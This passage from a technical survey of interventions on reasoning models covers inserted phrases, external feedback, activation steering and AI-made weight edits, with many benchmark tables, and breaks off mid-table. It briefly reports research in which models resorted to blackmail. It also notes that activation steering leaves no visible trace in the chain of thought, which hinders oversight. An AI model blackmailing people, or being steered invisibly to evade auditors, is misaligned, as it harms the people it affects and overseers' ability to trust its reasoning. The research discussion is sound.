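| Model and test | No intervention | NoWait | NCoTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 40.0% (2,109) | 40.0% (1,967) | 47.5% (1,884) |
| 1.5B, ARC-C (school science) | 49.8% (899) | 50.8% (812) | 54.9% (778) |
| 1.5B, GPQA | 31.1% (2,339) | 28.9% (1,992) | 32.2% (2,007) |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 83.0% (1,938) | 84.1% (1,211) | 85.4% (954) |
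| 7B, AMC 2023 | 45.0% (1,921) | 50.0% (1,894) | 52.5% (1,700) |
| 7B, ARC-C (school science) | 80.6% (1,232) | 80.3% (1,082) | 82.6% (979) |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.9% (2,474) | 38.9% (2,248) | 41.1% (2,192) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.3% (1,690) | 91.3% (1,147) | 92.6% (899) |

On average, NCoTS raised accuracy by 4.0 points on the smaller model and 3.5 on the larger, and used about 22% fewer tokens on both. These runs had to finish within 4,096 tokens, which penalises long thinking, so some of the accuracy gain may come from finishing in time. In a separate test on OlympiadBench, where the unmodified model averaged 8,765 tokens, NCoTS used 52% fewer tokens but raised accuracy only from 51.3% to 52.2%.

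In the same test, removing the progress term from the score gave 53.0% accuracy with 5,562 tokens, compared with 4,187 tokens for the full method. Without the potential term, accuracy fell to 48.7%, and Ling and colleagues found that the model wrote incoherent text to make up for badly chosen openings.

The trial words also use tokens. The size of the add-on for the 1.5B model implies about 16 candidates, and the model tries them all at around 3% of token positions. It would therefore discard roughly 45 trial tokens for every 100 it keeps, enough to cancel out a 22% saving if every token counts equally. The trials run in parallel and share their stored context, so they should add little delay. NCoTS also depends on blank lines to mark the steps and on a word list chosen for English maths and science.

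### Trying out whole steps

It is hard to tell from one word how a step will turn out. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) have the model write several versions of the next step and keep the best. They divide the work among three modules.

The When module decides whether to intervene. At each blank line, it measures the model's uncertainty about how to begin the next step, using the entropy of its token probabilities:

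$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The method intervenes if the entropy $H$ is above 0.3. Two openings with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 have an entropy of about 0.20, so the model continues without intervention. At 0.8 and 0.2 the entropy is 0.50, so the method intervenes.

The How module supplies the alternative continuations. In the standard version, one begins with "Okay, moving on" to push the reasoning forward, and another begins with "So, putting it all together" to prompt a summary. The model writes a full step from each opening, plus the step it would have written anyway.

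The Which module picks a winner by combining two measures, each normalised across the candidates:

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \cdot \text{Norm}\!\left(\frac{1}{\text{perplexity}}\right) + 0.4 \cdot \text{Norm}(\text{depth})$$

A step has low perplexity when the model assigns high probability to its tokens. Choosing steps by perplexity alone can make the model repeat itself. Depth measures how much the model's prediction of each token changes between its earlier layers and its last layer, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign of real work. On Qwen3-8B, dropping depth from the score lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 74.4%.

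They justify the uncertainty trigger with a short formula. Let $Q(a)$ be the expected value of taking action $a$ next, and $\pi(a)$ the chance that the model would take it. Forcing the action $a_I$ is then worth

$$Q(a_I) - \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)$$

If the model puts nearly all its probability on one action, and such actions are usually right, the sum is already close to the best available value, and forcing a different action can only hurt. If the probability is split between good and bad actions, the sum is an average that a good intervention can beat. The formula assumes that the operator knows which action is good. In practice, the trigger made little difference to accuracy, since intervening at every step gave 75.4%.

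The next table shows averages across six maths and science benchmarks. The percentages in brackets are the length of the final response relative to the unmodified model's.

| Model | No intervention | NoWait | Prompt Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-14B | 71.1% | 70.3% (58.4%) | 72.9% (50.4%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 73.3% (80.9%) | 74.3% (40.5%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5% | 74.6% (79.6%) | 75.8% (50.2%) |
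| Qwen3-14B | 77.1% | 77.3% (84.4%) | 77.6% (47.4%) |

These lengths leave out the steps that the method generated and then discarded. Yang and colleagues counted those separately for Qwen3-8B. On GPQA Diamond, the response shrank from 9,105 tokens to 3,986, but the model generated 7,045 in all, so the method saved 23% of tokens rather than 56%. On MATH-500, it saved 10% rather than 42%. The method still cut the time for a GPQA question from 715 seconds to 339, because the candidate steps run in parallel and shorter chains take less attention computation.

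Some of the accuracy gain here probably also comes from fewer runs reaching the token limit before they finish. The limit was 16,384 tokens, and Qwen3-8B averaged 9,414 on OlympiadBench without intervention, so some runs must have come close to the limit or hit it. NoWait, Prompt Intervention and a third method that stops early all raised accuracy on that benchmark, by 2.7 to 5.2 points, as one would expect if shorter thinking let more runs finish.

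The choice of alternatives can also hurt accuracy. When Yang and colleagues added an option to give the final answer straight away, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 58.1% without intervention to 46.5%. On GSM8K, the same option saved tokens without hurting accuracy. An earlier version that inserted phrases on a fixed schedule shortened the thinking on simple problems but lost accuracy on hard ones.

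*Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the uncertainty trigger to single tokens. The method intervenes only where the model is uncertain about the next token. It compares the model's prediction with one made under a contrasting prompt and exaggerates the difference. This raised a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model's average score on six benchmarks by 9.28%.

### Pausing for outside feedback

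All the methods so far rely on rules or on signals from inside the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, bring in a reader from outside. Their method, Think-with-Me, pauses the model whenever it writes a word such as "wait" and asks the reader, either a person or another language model, what it should do next. In slightly simplified form, the loop is:

```
thinking = ""
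rounds = 0

while the model has not ended its thinking:
    let the model write until it produces a trigger word
        or the end-of-thinking marker
    if it produced the end-of-thinking marker:
        leave the loop
    if rounds < 10:
        feedback = reader(question, thinking)
        add the feedback to the thinking, inside special tags
        rounds = rounds + 1
    else:
        add the end-of-thinking marker

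let the model write its answer
```

The reader model evaluates whether the steps are sound and whether they have reached a final answer. It then advises the reasoning model to continue, stop, change direction or refine its current reasoning. In most experiments, the reasoning model was R1-Qwen-7B and the reader was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is about ten times as large.

Think-with-Me also changes the model's weights. Qianyue Wang and colleagues trained a small add-on by reinforcement learning, with feedback arriving during the practice runs, and rewarded correct answers, the right format and brevity. The results below use a window of about 8,000 tokens, and the lengths include the feedback.

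| Test | R1-Qwen-7B | Think-with-Me |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.7% (1,110) | 95.8% (322) |
| MATH-500 | 84.1% (1,864) | 90.6% (1,082) |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% (3,375) | 73.9% (1,183) |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% (6,371) | 71.4% (1,964) |
| GPQA Diamond | 22.3% (5,021) | 65.2% (1,136) |
| LiveCodeBench | 22.3% (6,306) | 34.9% (1,249) |

These gains are far larger than any other method's, but there are several reasons to be wary of them. The 22.3% baseline on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing, while the same model scored 49.1% in the budget guidance experiments. On AIME 2024, three other tables in the paper give the length as 1,998 tokens instead of 1,183. The abstract gives the reduction in length relative to QwQ-32B as 81%, but it is 71% when calculated from the main results, or 51% with the longer figure. The gains also depend heavily on the weight given to the brevity reward in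 training, since halving it dropped AIME 2024 accuracy from 73.9% to 45.6%.

Some comparisons support the idea that feedback helps. Training with a length penalty and no feedback reached only 45.7% on AIME 2024. The 72B reader solves just 16.7% of those problems by itself, so it can't have been supplying the answers very often. Pausing at fixed intervals instead of at trigger words gave 38.3%, perhaps because the reader then received half-finished steps.

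Without the training, feedback had mixed effects. It lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 33.8% on AIME 2024 and from 84.1% to 75.2% on MATH-500, but raised it from 22.3% to 37.2% on GPQA Diamond and from 22.3% to 28.0% on LiveCodeBench. GSM8K barely changed. The two losses are awkward for the paper's theoretical argument, which uses a standard result from information theory. If $T$ is the right answer, $C$ the context and $F$ the feedback, then

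$$H(T \mid C, F) \le H(T \mid C)$$

For a reasoner that makes perfect use of $F$, extra information can't increase uncertainty about the answer on average. But a real model can misread good advice or lose track of its reasoning.

The cost is also higher than the lengths suggest. Feedback from the 72B model made up 13% to 25% of the total tokens, and the count includes it, but the reader also has to process the model's thinking. As a rough guide, a token costs an amount of arithmetic proportional to the size of the model handling it. On GPQA Diamond, the 7B model wrote about 894 tokens and the reader wrote 242. Even if the reader processed the thinking only once, the total in 7B-token equivalents would be

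$$894 + 242 \times \tfrac{72}{7} + 894 \times \tfrac{72}{7} \approx 12{,}600$$

The model without feedback used 5,021. Reading is quick because the model processes the tokens in parallel, so the method may still be faster, but it probably takes more computation overall.

Human readers wrote much less, and their feedback made up 2% to 4% of the tokens. On samples of 90 attempts per benchmark, they did about as well as the 72B model. The score on AIME 2025 was 61.1% with human readers and 55.6% with the 72B model, while on AIME 2024 it was 61.6% with human readers and 65.6% with the model. The readers needed about 3 seconds per GSM8K problem and about a minute per AIME 2025 problem.

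*Intervene When It Doubts*, presented at ICML 2026, describes Conjunction-Guided Intervention, a method that treats conjunctions such as "wait" as signs of doubt and pauses there for feedback from a person or a language model. It uses the same triggers, two feedback criteria and training method as Think-with-Me. The paper is probably a later version of the same work, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

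### Adding or removing reflection

Budget forcing adds reflection by appending "Wait", while NoWait removes it. Researchers have reported gains from both, sometimes on the same test. On GSM8K, Ringel and colleagues gained 2.0 points by appending "Wait" to R1-Qwen-1.5B's thinking, and Ling and colleagues gained 1.1 points by banning the word on the same model.

Banning "wait" isn't the exact opposite of appending it. Appending "Wait" acts when the model tries to stop, and by then it normally has an answer, while a ban acts on every step, including those before there is an answer to check. NoWait also bans "alternatively", so it suppresses both checking an old result and starting a new approach, and suppressing one may have quite different effects from suppressing the other.

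The repair-and-break formula accounts for much of the rest, since reconsidering can repair an answer only if it is wrong and may break it if it is right. On 200 MATH-500 problems, Qianyue Wang and colleagues found that extending the reasoning at a conjunction raised accuracy when the model had not yet reached the right answer and lowered it once the model had. This is partly true by construction, since accuracy cannot fall on a run that has not reached the right answer, but it shows the importance of how often a model is still wrong when it starts to reflect.

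On problems within a model's reach, reflection seems to change the first answer fairly rarely. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks and found that reflection mostly confirmed the first answer. The same paper found that training on examples with more reflection still made models better, mainly by improving their first answers.

Most of the evidence suggests that reflection helps more on hard problems, where there are more mistakes to correct. NoWait did little harm to the distilled Qwen3 models on AMC 2023 but greatly reduced their accuracy on AIME 2025. In Yang and colleagues' tests on easier benchmarks, the same three models did slightly better with NoWait than without it. Stronger models seem to need less of their reflection. QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus both improved on AIME 2025 with NoWait, and *ReflCtrl* (2025), which suppresses reflection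 through the model's activations, also found reflection largely redundant in stronger models.

Yu and colleagues tested size more directly by applying their ban to two R1-distilled models.

| Test | 1.5B | 1.5B with ban | 7B | 7B with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 28.0% | 28.5% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 8.9% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
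| GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 89.5% |

The ban helped both models on the two general tests. On maths, it hurt the smaller model on both tests and the larger one on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues suggest that the 7B model has more ways to rephrase a check without the banned words. Banning random words instead gave lower scores in all eight cases, so the gains don't come from disruption in general.

A limit of 4,096 tokens probably explains the gain on AIME 2024, which would otherwise count against the idea that hard problems need reflection. AIME solutions often exceed that limit, so a ban that shortens the thinking lets more of them finish. The limit must have affected the general tests too. The 1.5B model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so many of its runs can't have produced a usable answer.

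Whether verification helps also depends on the task. Checking a remembered fact is useful on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. When Yang and colleagues applied NoWait to R1-Qwen-14B, accuracy on one version of the test fell from 56.0% to 46.9%, and the responses became slightly longer. Prompt Intervention scored 58.3% in its standard form and 59.1% with an added option to verify. On grade-school maths problems with an irrelevant detail added, where rechecking gives the model another chance to be misled by that detail, the verification option lowered the score from 85.0% to 83.7%.

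Wrong answers contain more reflection than right ones. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that accuracy on AIME fell as the number of reflection words rose, and Yang and colleagues counted 12.5 times as many verification steps in Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on MATH-500 as in its right ones. Advocates of removing reflection often cite this pattern, but as with switching, it is weak evidence, because models reflect more on problems they find hard and get more of those wrong.

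An operator who can't tell whether the current answer is right has to rely on average results, which favour removing some reflection when a strong model is doing routine maths. A small or distilled model working on competition problems should keep its reflection if it has enough tokens to finish, and so should a model answering factual questions. Banning words that express doubt also carries a risk that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models often express doubt just after someone has tampered with their thinking, so a ban might make it harder for them to recover.

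## Steering the model's internal activations as it thinks

In activation steering, the operator adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations while it computes the next token. This aims to change a behaviour, such as expressing doubt, however the model would have worded it, whereas a model banned from using reflection words can still express doubt in other words.

### From two averages to a steering vector

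A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and the final vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

To build a steering vector, the operator picks a layer and records the activations there on text that shows a behaviour, such as backtracking, and on text that doesn't. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

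$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

During generation, the software replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the operator recorded four of them:

| Type of step | Recorded activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | (4, 3) and (6, 1) | (5, 2) |
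| Ordinary | (1, 0) and (3, 2) | (2, 1) |

Subtracting the averages gives $v = (3, 1)$. If $h = (4, 2)$ when the model is about to backtrack, then $\alpha = -0.5$ moves $h$ to $(2.5, 1.5)$, close to the average for ordinary steps.

Now suppose that only the first number relates to backtracking. Later layers use the second to determine whether the current result is positive or negative, and its average differs between the two groups only by chance. The second number stays positive at $\alpha = -0.5$, but at $\alpha = -4$ the activation becomes $(-8, -2)$, so the later layers continue with the wrong sign. The first number is also far outside its recorded range of 1 to 6, and the later layers may never have processed such a value in training.

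Even a perfectly clean vector, $(3, 0)$, would do damage at high strength. Layers rescale an activation to a standard length before using it, so what matters is mainly its direction. Suppose a positive result is $(4, 2)$ and a negative one is $(4, -2)$. Rescaled, they are $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.89, -0.45)$, which are easy to tell apart. With $\alpha = -20$ they become $(-1.00, 0.04)$ and $(-1.00, -0.04)$, which are nearly identical because the steering vector determines almost all of the direction. A real model steered this strongly tends to repeat itself or write nonsense.

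Steering an activation can change the next token the model writes, which then affects the rest of the text. It can also affect later tokens directly, since the model can use the altered activation through attention when generating them. In the REACT experiments described earlier, nearly all of the benefit came from changing the next token.

### Steering behaviours and speed

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for behaviours that set reasoning models apart. They ran models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 300 tasks in 10 categories and compared them with ordinary models such as GPT-4o. The reasoning models expressed uncertainty, thought up examples to test a hypothesis, and backtracked. Venhoff and colleagues found vectors in the activations that correspond to these behaviours. Adding or subtracting these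 vectors adjusted how much a model backtracked or expressed uncertainty. The results were consistent across two R1-distilled models.

Controlling a behaviour doesn't necessarily improve the answers. In terms of the repair-and-break formula, a model that backtracks less will probably repair fewer wrong answers and break fewer right ones, and either effect could be larger.

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, therefore treats how to steer and when to steer as separate problems. It identifies a vector that moves a model between fast and slow thinking, and reports that steering with it gives a better trade-off between accuracy and token use than prompting does. It then estimates the difficulty of the reasoning in real time, so that the model can speed up on easy steps and slow down on hard ones. The average gains were modest, with accuracy rising by 1.3% and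 token use falling by 8.6%, but the method required no training. As with budget guidance, the vector contains no information about the task.

### Why a stronger push stops helping

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, also from NeurIPS 2025, reports that a single direction captured the tendency of R1-distilled models to overthink. Steering against it helped at first, but the benefit levelled off and then shrank as the steering strength $\alpha$ grew.

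The paper's explanation is that the steering vector contains noise. Activations have many dimensions, but the ones related to overthinking lie close to a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions. The vector, a difference of averages, also has components that point off that surface, and steering adds this noise to the activations.

A rough calculation shows how large the noise can get. Suppose each average uses $n$ activations with $d$ numbers each, and every number varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared length of the noise in $v$ is then

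$$\frac{2d\sigma^2}{n}$$

The noise in any one number may be tiny, but a real activation has a thousand or more numbers, so the noise can add up. Multiplying $v$ by $\alpha$ also multiplies the noise, while the benefit stops growing once the model no longer overthinks. Past some strength, increasing $\alpha$ further adds mostly noise.

The remedy is to project the vector onto the surface before using it. In the simplest case the surface is flat, and the operator keeps the $k$ directions in which activations vary most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the cleaned vector is

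$$\hat v = QQ^\top v$$

If $k$ is a tenth of $d$, this removes about nine tenths of the squared noise. In the two-dimensional example, it could turn $(3, 1)$ into $(3, 0)$, which would preserve the sign of the result. A large $\alpha$ could still push the first number out of range.

Manifold Steering cut the output tokens of R1-distilled models by up to 71% while keeping or improving accuracy on several maths benchmarks. The steered models also used fewer tokens on code and factual questions.

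More data won't help if the two sets of text differ in some other systematic way. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, point out that activations from step-by-step and direct answers also differ because of formatting and wordiness, so the difference between them reflects these as well as reasoning. They instead used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then strengthened one or a few features, only at the first generated token.

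Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.5% on grade-school maths problems when told to answer directly. With steering, it scored 73.3% and wrote 83 tokens on average, while prompting it to reason step by step gave 79.3% with 234 tokens. The same steering barely changed its score on graduate-level science questions (28.7% before, 28.2% after). The sparse features worked better than ordinary difference vectors on every model He and colleagues tested.

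### Attention heads tied to backtracking and checking

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether particular heads are associated with what they call non-linear reasoning, such as backtracking and verification. They split chains of thought into steps at blank lines and labelled a step non-linear if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". For each head, they trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the head's activation at the end of the step. On R1-Qwen-1.5B, the classifiers for some heads were over 85% accurate, while classifiers trained on activations at random tokens performed near chance.

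For the best 7% of heads, they averaged the activations over all non-linear steps to get $v$ and applied

$$\hat x = x - \alpha v$$

Because of the minus sign, a positive $\alpha$ here weakens the behaviour. This $v$ is a plain average, not a difference, so it also contains whatever non-linear steps share with all other steps.

In the researchers' worked example, R1-Qwen-1.5B normally solved a problem in 17 steps, the tenth of which began with "Alternatively". When they weakened non-linear reasoning just before that step, the model continued its existing line of reasoning and finished in 12 steps. When they strengthened it after the tenth step, the model took 45 steps. All three runs reached the right answer, so the 28 steps that the longest run added to the normal 17 were overthinking.

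The pattern also held across 100 problems, where the model averaged 22.83 steps and the number of non-linear steps changed with $\alpha$. Applying the same edit to the heads with the least accurate classifiers barely changed the number of steps, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model's activations.

Their full method, CREST, has no $\alpha$ to tune. With $v$ cleaned by projection and scaled to length 1, it removes the part of the activation that lies along $v$, then stretches the rest back to the original length:

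$$\hat x = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert x - (x^\top v)\,v\rVert}\,\bigl(x - (x^\top v)\,v\bigr)$$

This prevents the runaway values from the two-dimensional example. The table shows accuracy, with average tokens in brackets.

| Model and test | No steering | CREST |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 72.5% (8,951) | 90.0% (5,584) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AMC 2023 | 87.5% (5,912) | 92.5% (3,937) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 43.3% (12,139) | 43.3% (8,083) |
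| R1-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 57.7% (12,747) | 61.0% (10,274) |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2025 | 50.0% (22,930) | 56.7% (17,665) |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 73.3% (15,936) | 73.3% (14,568) |
| Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench | 66.5% (15,307) | 73.1% (15,317) |

The savings in tokens are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. The headline gain of 17.5 points is seven more problems solved out of 40, and gpt-oss-20b's gain is two more out of 30. The paper also gives two different results for R1-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2025, a rise from 20% to 30% in one table and from 17.0% to 20.3% in another. On graduate science questions, R1-Qwen-32B rose from 32.3% to 40.9%, but its starting score is far below the 7B model's 49.1% in the budget guidance experiments. Zhenyu Zhang and colleagues chose how many heads to steer (38%) by testing on AIME 2022 to 2024, which also appears among their results.

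CREST used fewer tokens than the thought-switching penalty when tested with R1-Qwen-7B on AIME 2022 to 2024, at the same accuracy. The model used 13,709 tokens with neither method, 11,112 with the penalty and 9,488 with CREST, and scored 44.4% in all three cases. A few runs repeated themselves until they hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, with or without steering.

### Readable doesn't mean steerable

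In October 2026, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues reported in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* that they found no steering vector that reliably helped a model reason correctly. They were testing the idea that if activations show whether a model is backtracking, they might also show whether it is on the right track, and an operator could then steer it that way.

Nwadike and colleagues built a task called ChainSearch from the numbers game Countdown. The model gets six numbers and has to combine some of them to reach a target. It writes out every move, and writes a special word, BACK, when it returns to an earlier position. In one training example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. The trace starts with 6 × 75, returns to the beginning, and then reaches the target with 10 × 50 − 75. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on this task from scratch. The model was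 small enough for them to test steering at many layers, heads and points in the trace.

The game is useful because a program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable. The researchers tried to read from the activations whether the target was still reachable and whether the final answer would be right. Even early in the trace, a simple classifier predicted the answer's correctness better than chance. By the end, it scored a trace that would succeed higher than one that would fail about 94% of the time.

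They then built steering vectors in three ways: from the classifier's own weights, from the difference between the average activations for right and wrong traces, and by optimising a vector directly to make right answers more likely. In tests on 256 problems, steering attention heads with the average-difference vector fixed five answers and broke four others at its best setting. The optimised vector fixed five and broke three in its best case. The classifier's direction, applied to all 22 heads, fixed three and broke seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

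The vectors changed the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked, but they didn't make it better at the game. This is probably because the right move depends on the numbers, while a fixed vector is the same in every problem. Like "Wait", it contains no information about the task, such as the fact that 10 × 50 is a good start here.

The model is tiny and the task artificial, so this result doesn't refute the gains on larger models. Nwadike and colleagues argue that if steering a behaviour such as reflection can raise accuracy, optimising a vector directly for accuracy should give the same improvement. That seems right only when the model has a bad habit to correct. R1-distilled models often reflect too much, and a fixed vector that counters such a habit can help on most problems, but it may not help a model without one.

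### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

A dispute in November 2026 concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba that gets stuck in loops, repeating the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's maths without any gradient-based training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. They presented this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks, and predicted that language models would soon replace the usual training algorithms.

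Honnibal (2026) objected the next day, in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, that the post's summary conflates experiments that used different techniques. In some, Astra identified a network's purpose from its raw numbers alone, but to fix Qwen it wrote Python programs.

Barry (2026) went through Astra's logs in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*. Astra had written four pairs of short texts, each a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through Qwen and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of text, scaled to length 1, as a loop direction $u$. This is the standard way to build a steering vector.

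Astra then built the direction into the weights of two of the 24 layers. The last step of a layer multiplies a matrix by a list of activations $a_j$, so its output is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns $w_j$:

$$\sum_j a_j\, w_j$$

Each column points partly along $u$, by the amount $u \cdot w_j$. Astra's edit subtracted a multiple of that part from each chosen column:

$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u$$

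With $\alpha = 1$, the column no longer pushes the model towards looping. Astra settled on $\alpha = 6$, so a column that used to add 0.2 along $u$ now adds −1.0. Putting the new columns into the sum shows what the edit does to the residual stream $x$:

$$x' = x + s\,u, \qquad s = -\alpha \sum_{j\ \text{edited}} a_j\,(u \cdot w_j)$$

This is the steering formula with a strength $s$ that depends on the current activations. The edit pushes back strongly when the edited columns would have pushed the model strongly towards a loop, and does nothing when they are inactive.

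Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, focus their criticism on this point. They show that Astra's edit is a special case of context-dependent activation steering, and conclude that Astra acted like a clever researcher using known techniques. They also improved on the edit by training a separate vector to determine $s$. But they credit Astra with one good choice, the use of short made-up texts, which gave a much better direction than Qwen's real output did.

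Astra tested its versions on small batches of maths problems, and Barry lists the results:

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns in both layers, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| All columns, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| All columns, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns in each layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

The random direction, an important control, had almost no effect. Choosing the columns and $\alpha$ took Astra about eight hours. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, which a solver finished in about a minute. The goal was to find the smallest edit that pushed looping tokens away from $u$ and left productive ones nearly unchanged. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. Barry scored 47.8% with a loop direction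 from a simple repetition detector that used no language model.

The critics are right about the mechanism, since the equivalence follows from algebra. Astra still went from diagnosis to working fix with very little help, though the prompt did mention looping as a possible problem. But the result shows little about improving reasoning in general. The edit reduced the share of Qwen's answers that hit the 32,768-token limit from 93% to 33%. Takehi and colleagues found that Astra could barely improve the maths of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle but can't add an ability.

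Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, reached the same conclusion using Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and reading and visual maths as the tasks. One of their cases shows a risk of steering for brevity. Qwen had 256 tokens per maths answer and ran out on two thirds of them, so Claude built a "be concise" direction from pairs of long and short answers. The short answers also skipped reasoning, the direction captured this too, and accuracy fell from 26.6% to 14.1%. With better pairs, the edit raised accuracy by 4.3 points on held-out practice problems but lowered it from 24.8% to 17.1% on a different, harder set of 246 questions.

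### A fine-tuned edit that amounts to three vectors

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, was the first to test whether ordinary training could stop the loops with an equally small edit. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, using Qwen's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, depending on the size of the edit. The smallest edit changed 140 weights, and training took between two and nine minutes on one GPU.

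Most of the changed weights in the smaller edits turned out to belong to just four matrix columns in the first three layers. The activations that multiply these columns hardly vary. One averaged 2.24 with a standard deviation of 0.18. If such an activation stays close to its average $\mu_c$, then changing its column by $\Delta_c$ adds almost the same vector at every token. For each layer, the total is

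$$b = \sum_c \mu_c\,\Delta_c$$

Many networks have a built-in constant of this kind, called a bias. Qwen's linear layers have none, but training produced one anyway. This is steering with a constant strength, unlike Astra's edit, whose strength varies.

Syed tested the idea by training only those four columns, working out the vector for each of the three layers, and adding the three vectors to the unedited model. On 96 MATH-500 problems, the unedited model scored 11.5%, the fine-tuned edit 42.7%, and the unedited model with the three fixed vectors 45.8%. The vectors matched the edit's accuracy, but the model finished its thinking on only 57 problems with the vectors, compared with 69 with the edit. Position also mattered, since writing the sum of all three vectors into a single column in the first layer gave only about 21% on the full test.

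The edit changed the path of the model's thinking so that it reached a natural end, rather than making the end-of-thinking marker more likely everywhere. On looping text, the marker was on average slightly less likely than before. At the points where the edited model stopped, the unedited model would usually have stopped too, giving the marker a probability above 50% in 94% of cases, but it never reached those points. A forced stop, by contrast, ends the thinking wherever it happens to be.

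With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, compared with 45.7% for Syed's edit of 1,398 weights. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and Syed's scored 39.5%. A combination of Astra's edit and a larger one of Syed's at half strength scored 62.2% and used about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. Syed chose the best of three strengths using scores from the same test, but the next best still scored 59.8%.

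A much simpler baseline, the unedited model with thinking turned off, scored 41.0%. At the short limit, steering only raised the thinking model's score to about that level.

### What steering gains and loses against inserted text

The operator can vary the strength of steering smoothly and apply it at every step. Steering uses no tokens and doesn't depend on the model treating an inserted sentence as its own.

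Steering activations is much harder to set up than steering with text. A sentence takes a minute to write, while a vector requires labelled text, a choice of layer and strength, and new measurements for each model. The operator also needs access to the activations, which users of closed models lack. Goedecke points out in a blog post on steering that companies with that access usually just train the model to behave as they want.

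A vector is also a poor way to supply information. Adding a vector for "more careful reasoning" won't give a model the fact that the tax applies to the reduced price. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, an inserted sentence often changed the model's move, while a steering vector hardly ever did.

The two methods also leave different evidence. A reader can find an inserted sentence in the chain of thought unless someone deletes it from the record, but steering adds no text, and the model samples every word itself. The 12-step solution in the attention-head example would look like any other short solution, which matters to anyone who relies on the trace for oversight. An auditor with the original weights could run the text through the unsteered model and look for words it would rarely have produced. In Syed's test, the most likely next token differed between the edited and unedited models at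 about 7% of positions. Someone who has only the text can't make that comparison, so they can't tell that anyone intervened.

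## How models react to reasoning they did not write

An inserted sentence changes the answer only if the model builds on it. The model may instead ignore the sentence, or write "Wait, no" and correct it. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Okcu and colleagues reversed a model's move with one sentence, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues got models to reason from the claim that Volvo is Italian. But when Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten doubts, the rate of blackmail barely changed.

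### Seven kinds of disturbance

Von Recum and colleagues ran the largest test, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They collected chains of thought that led to right answers from nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They split each chain into steps at the blank lines and stopped it about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. Then they made one of seven changes and had the same model continue from there eight times.

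| Change | What the model had to continue from |
|---|---|
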